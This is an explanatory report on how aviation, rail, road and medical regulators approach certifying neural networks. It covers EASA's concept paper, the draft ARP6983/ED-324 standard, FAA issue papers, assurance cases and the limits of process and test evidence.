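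The concept paper goes further than the rules, and EASA (2026) released its proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 for comment until 12 August. Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for its own actions, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. It also covers Level 3, advanced automation, where the human user may be elsewhere or not involved during the operation. The level describes how much the system does without a person and is separate from the DAL, which describes how bad a failure would be. A Level 1 system that only advises a person can therefore still be highly critical.

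SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a technical standard, numbered ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe, that might do for networks what DO-178C does for code. The seventh draft, in 2025, covered only networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in use, up to DAL C. A first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. *EUROCAE's WG-114*, the committee's page, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

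The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works from individual applications rather than general rules. Its 2024 roadmap sets out principles, such as starting with low-criticality functions and approving only networks that have stopped learning, and it settles new questions in "issue papers" with each applicant. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the draft standard's emphasis on the development process rather than on the finished network. In meetings with industry, the FAA has instead described characteristics of the trained model that applicants should turn into requirements:

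- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its operating domain
- its expected error in use, and the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much its output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs.

Each item on the FAA's list concerns the network itself or its data. Expected error has to be estimated statistically, but a verifier can prove a bound on sensitivity, or a designer can build in a Lipschitz bound. The list is therefore closer to verification than EASA's definition of learning assurance is, although meeting it doesn't require a proof.

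### What has been accepted or demonstrated

The best-documented case is the Recommended Cruise Level function from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer. It suggests efficient altitudes to pilots, using a compact network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so bad advice has minor consequences and the function is assigned DAL D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating domain, the data and training procedure, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper. The agreement establishes how Collins can show compliance but does not approve a product.

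Choosing DAL D also avoided the hardest question, because at that level DO-178C requires tests of the high-level requirements but neither tracing down to the code nor structural coverage, the two steps that don't work for a neural network. The conventional algorithm can presumably also supply the right answer for any input, as the table did for ACAS Xu. Bezzecchi and colleagues take the project as proof that existing processes can certify new machine-learning algorithms. The project supports this for low-criticality functions that already have a specification, but provides little evidence that they can certify a runway detector.

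Christensen and colleagues cite work showing that a network for classifying runway signs could be developed at DAL C in a way compatible with conventional assurance processes, although this was a demonstration and not an approval. In 2025, EASA was handling its first applications individually and expected to approve some by the end of the year. It initially accepts only supervised learning completed before deployment, and it accepts no learned component at DAL A or B. Developers also may not lower a network's level on the grounds that it is only a small part of a larger system.

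By this standard, the systems that motivate most verification research cannot be certified. A wrong advisory from a collision avoidance system could steer two aircraft into each other, and a camera that guides a landing without a pilot's supervision could cause a crash.

### Roads, railways and medical devices

Regulators in other fields combine the same kinds of evidence in different proportions.

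| Field | Main documents | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Assurance case, supported by evidence from the whole development |
| Automated driving | UN Regulation No. 157 and newer UN rules | Audit of the manufacturer, safety case, tests on track and road |
| Railways | EN 50129, EN 50716 | Safety case, with formal proof among the recommended techniques |
| Medical devices | US and EU device rules | Quality system and measured clinical performance |

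An assurance case, which many standards call a safety case, starts from a top claim such as "the train detector is acceptably safe at this crossing". Developers split this claim into smaller ones until they can attach evidence to each, and they state the context and assumptions. Zhao and colleagues draw up such a case for a neural network. Their top claim depends on the network having every safety-related property. They develop the reliability branch and mark the others, including robustness and interpretability, as undeveloped.

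The main advantage of an assurance case as a regulatory instrument is that this marking lets a reviewer see when a claim has no support, whereas a checklist might have no line for the claim. But the notation does not show whether the evidence is strong enough. The diagram will look complete if a developer attaches 10,000 successful test images to the claim "detects every train in fog".

Assurance cases can contain proofs. Christensen and colleagues describe an assurance case for a Safety Net, organised around the objectives of the draft aviation standard. In this assurance case, exact agreement with the original table counts as exhaustive verification of the requirements.

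Railway standards come closest to requiring proof. They recommend formal methods for the most critical software, and engineers have long used these methods to verify interlockings, the systems that stop signals from sending two trains onto the same track. A camera system that detects trains has no comparable property to prove, so the argument for its safety would have to rest on data and tests.

Medical regulators rely most on measured performance. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI, many for reading medical scans, without asking for a model of how the network reaches its answer. The agency also lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes, including retraining, with the tests each new version must pass. A retrained network that stays within the approved plan doesn't need a new application. Relying on measured performance works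 better for a scan that a radiologist also examines than for a system that must act within a second.

The EU's AI Act preserves these differences between sectors. Its high-risk requirements apply directly to medical devices, but apply to cars, aircraft and trains mainly through those sectors' own laws, according to *Mondaq's EU AI Act News (2026)*. The obligations for AI used as a safety component in products start on 2 August 2028.

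### Whether process evidence is enough

Conventional software provides the best argument for relying on process evidence. Nobody has tested level A software for three billion hours, and few developers prove all of it correct, yet authorities approve it and airliners have flown with it for decades. Zhao and colleagues, following earlier work on software reliability, interpret the activities in DO-178C as evidence of "possible perfection", meaning a degree of confidence that the program contains no faults. If careful development justifies such confidence in code, it might also do so for a network when applied to data and training. Detailed records help an auditor who finds an anomaly trace that version of the model back through its training to the raw data.

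The comparison fails because reviewers cannot read a network the way they read code. Under DO-178C, they compare a requirement with a line of code, and either may reveal a mistake in the other. With a network, they can inspect the images, labels and training records, but they cannot interpret the resulting weights. A flawless process can also produce different networks that an audit of the process would not distinguish. Yip and colleagues found that networks that differ only in their random starting values can all add correctly and still work differently inside.

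Perfection is also the wrong target for many networks. Zhao and colleagues divide a network's error into three parts. One arises because training didn't find the best weights, another because even the best weights for that architecture fall short, and the third because the input doesn't determine the answer. If two people disagree about whether a blurred image shows a train, no network's answer can match both of theirs. Better development can reduce the first two parts but not the third. The same tension appears in the committee's slides on ARP6983, which describe a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, but on the same page equate safety in machine learning with performance thresholds and accepted errors.

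For low-criticality functions, test results can make up for much of this. A hundred copies running in a realistic simulator would need about four months without a major failure to show, with 95% confidence, that such failures occur no more often than allowed. For hazardous failures, they would need more than 34 years. The limit at DAL C is therefore close to where testing becomes impractical, although EASA's stated reasons are limited operating experience and the lack of accepted assurance techniques. The joint committee has not agreed on even initial guidance for levels A and B.
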